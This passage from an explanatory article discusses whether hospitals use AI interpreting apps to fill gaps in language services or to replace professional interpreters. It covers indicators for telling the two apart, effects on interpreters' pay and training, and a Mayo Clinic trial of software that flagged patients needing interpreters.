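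Many of these patients already rely on a relative to interpret or have no interpreter. *Use of Untrained Interpreters in the Inpatient Setting* (2026) used a language model to search 23,245 clinical notes, written between 2019 and 2023 at one large American hospital, about patients who preferred a language other than English. Only 25.5% of the notes mentioned a professional interpreter. Staff recorded an ad hoc interpreter, usually a relative, in 14.9% of admissions, and did so more often for languages other than Spanish. Nearly three quarters of the notes that recorded an ad hoc interpreter gave no reason for using one. Many notes don't describe a conversation, so the notes that don't mention an interpreter can't be used to count the patients who went without one. But the hospital was plainly not giving every patient the standard that the critics want to protect.

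The critical article accepts AI as a supplement when no professional interpreter is available, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their real disagreement is over whether a hospital that buys an app to fill gaps will continue to use it only for that purpose.

Money is the main reason for doubt. Vendors told Haynes that AI can cut costs by 50% to 70%. But an app that serves only patients who previously had no interpreter adds an expense, so savings on that scale have to come from work that people now do, whether interpreting or drafting written translations. Other public services are already considering AI to save money. Murphy (2026), in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, reports that Ireland's courts spend about €4 million a year on interpreting and translation.

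Software also tends to cover the languages in which interpreters are easiest to find. Equiti, an American interpreting company, bought the AI interpreter Lexi in October 2026. According to Pennic, Lexi handles more than 35 languages, while Equiti's human interpreters cover more than 250. Lexi is therefore better suited to replacing a Spanish interpreter than to filling in when no Khmu interpreter is available. However, Equiti says it will keep human interpreters for complex decisions and for patients who ask for them.

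By contrast, the Californian organisations that Haynes interviewed say AI is changing interpreters' work rather than replacing them. Most of the interviewees were running the projects, but the limits they place on AI interpreting support their account.

### How to tell gap-filling from replacement

Two imaginary hospitals show why a single figure isn't enough. Both start from the same position, and each has 1,000 conversations a month with patients who need language help.

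| Who interprets | Before the app | Hospital A, a year later | Hospital B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Machine | 0 | 350 | 500 |
| Relative or other ad hoc interpreter | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Nobody | 350 | 150 | 150 |

Both hospitals can truthfully announce that conversations with no interpreter have fallen by 57%. But in Hospital B, professionals interpret half as many conversations as before. Some patients there are better off and others worse off, and the 57% figure doesn't count those who are worse off.

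A hospital therefore needs several indicators:

| Indicator | If AI is filling gaps | If AI is replacing people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with nobody interpreting | Fall | May also fall |
| Relatives interpreting | Fall | Change little |
| Professional hours per 100 patients with LEP | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Wait for a human | Same or shorter | Longer |
| When staff use the app | Mostly nights and unanswered calls | Mostly office hours |
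| Consent and bad news through the app | Almost none | Rising |

Professional interpreters' hours can fall without any important loss, for example if the app takes over meal orders that used to take them an hour a day. The hospital should therefore separately count the hours that professionals spend on conversations requiring a human, and those hours should not fall. Waits can also lengthen because more patients need interpreters, so the hospital should compare wait times with demand.

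All of this depends on having figures from before the launch, and three months of them would be a reasonable minimum. Introducing the app on a few wards at a time would also help, because the hospital could use the remaining wards to see what would have changed without it. The hospital should also decide in advance when to stop. For example, it might pause the rollout if professional interpreters' hours on those conversations fall by 10% or if the slowest tenth of calls take twice as long to answer.

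### Interpreters' pay and training

No published study appears to have measured how AI interpreting affects medical interpreters' pay, hiring or training. Freelancers would probably be affected first, given how the work is organised. Suppose an interpreter earns 60 cents a minute, within the usual range in CCHI's survey, and interprets for 3,000 minutes a month. If an app takes a third of those minutes, monthly income falls from $1,800 to $1,200, although the interpreter still has to be available for the same hours. Some would leave, and the hospital would notice only when waits for a human interpreter grew longer.

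Interpreters of rare languages are especially easy to lose because demand for them is already unsteady. An official at the Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that a few members can need a great deal of interpreting for a while and then very little, which makes it hard to keep interpreters available. Paying these interpreters a retainer as well as a fee per minute would make their work more secure but would cost more. A hospital that saves money by using AI for Spanish meal orders should spend some of the savings on these retainers.

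Training may also suffer, because new interpreters presumably learn on simple conversations, which a cautious hospital gives to the app. A hospital could reserve some of these conversations for trainees, or have trainees practise as raters while an experienced interpreter checks their ratings. Haynes recommends training interpreters to supervise AI and check its quality, which would create some paid work, though probably less than the app removes.

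### Using AI to extend human interpreting

AI can also save interpreters time by drafting written translations. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge. They now correct drafts from a company called Jaide Health, which Haynes reports takes 5 to 10 minutes. This saving is far larger than the 45% that Brewster and colleagues measured for Spanish, so some of it may come from less copying and formatting, or from less thorough checking. In the company's own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries were medically acceptable. Patients benefit most if the interpreters spend the saved time at bedsides.

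Software can also find patients who need an interpreter and aren't getting one. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had more than 9,000 admissions a year in which the patient preferred a language other than English, and only 14% to 16% of these patients saw an in-person interpreter at any point. *Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care* (Strechen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) sets out a trial of software meant to raise that share among the sickest patients.

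The software gave each patient a complexity score, based on an existing model that predicts who needs palliative care and on details such as length of stay and time in intensive care. At 7 a.m. on weekdays, a staff member checked the list of patients and sent it to the interpreting department, with the highest scores first. A coordinator there messaged each patient's nurse to explain how to book an interpreter.

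The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with usual care and the wards switch to the new system in a random order. It ran across 35 units from May 2023 to June 2024. *Improving in-person interpreter utilization in complex care* reports results for 749 admissions under usual care and 672 with the software. Patients in the two groups got an interpreter about equally fast. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in each group first saw one, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.29), so the software's effect could have been anywhere from lowering that rate by 19% to raising it by 29%.

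The abstract gives no figure for the main outcome, whether patients got an in-person interpreter at all. It describes the odds ratio only as close to or above 1, and concludes that the findings support a larger trial. That conclusion is generous to the software, but the trial was much smaller than planned and can't rule out a modest benefit. Strechen and colleagues had expected 6,000 to 8,400 eligible patients, and the final analysis had 1,421 admissions.

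The design of the service may explain more than the quality of the predictions does. The software added no interpreters, and a busy nurse who received the message still had to arrange a visit. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings*, a review of attempts to raise interpreter use, describes a children's hospital that put a telephone with a one-touch connection to an interpreter at every bed, trained staff briefly and added a reminder to the electronic record. The share of surveyed families who always had a professional interpreter rose from 53.3% to 71.8%. Interpreter use stayed at 54% in an emergency department that trained staff, added a language question at check-in and went from one video device to three.

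Neither hospital randomised anyone, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the Mayo trial. Still, they suggest that the interpreting department could use Mayo's list differently, by sending an interpreter on the morning round to the patients at the top of it without waiting for a nurse to ask.
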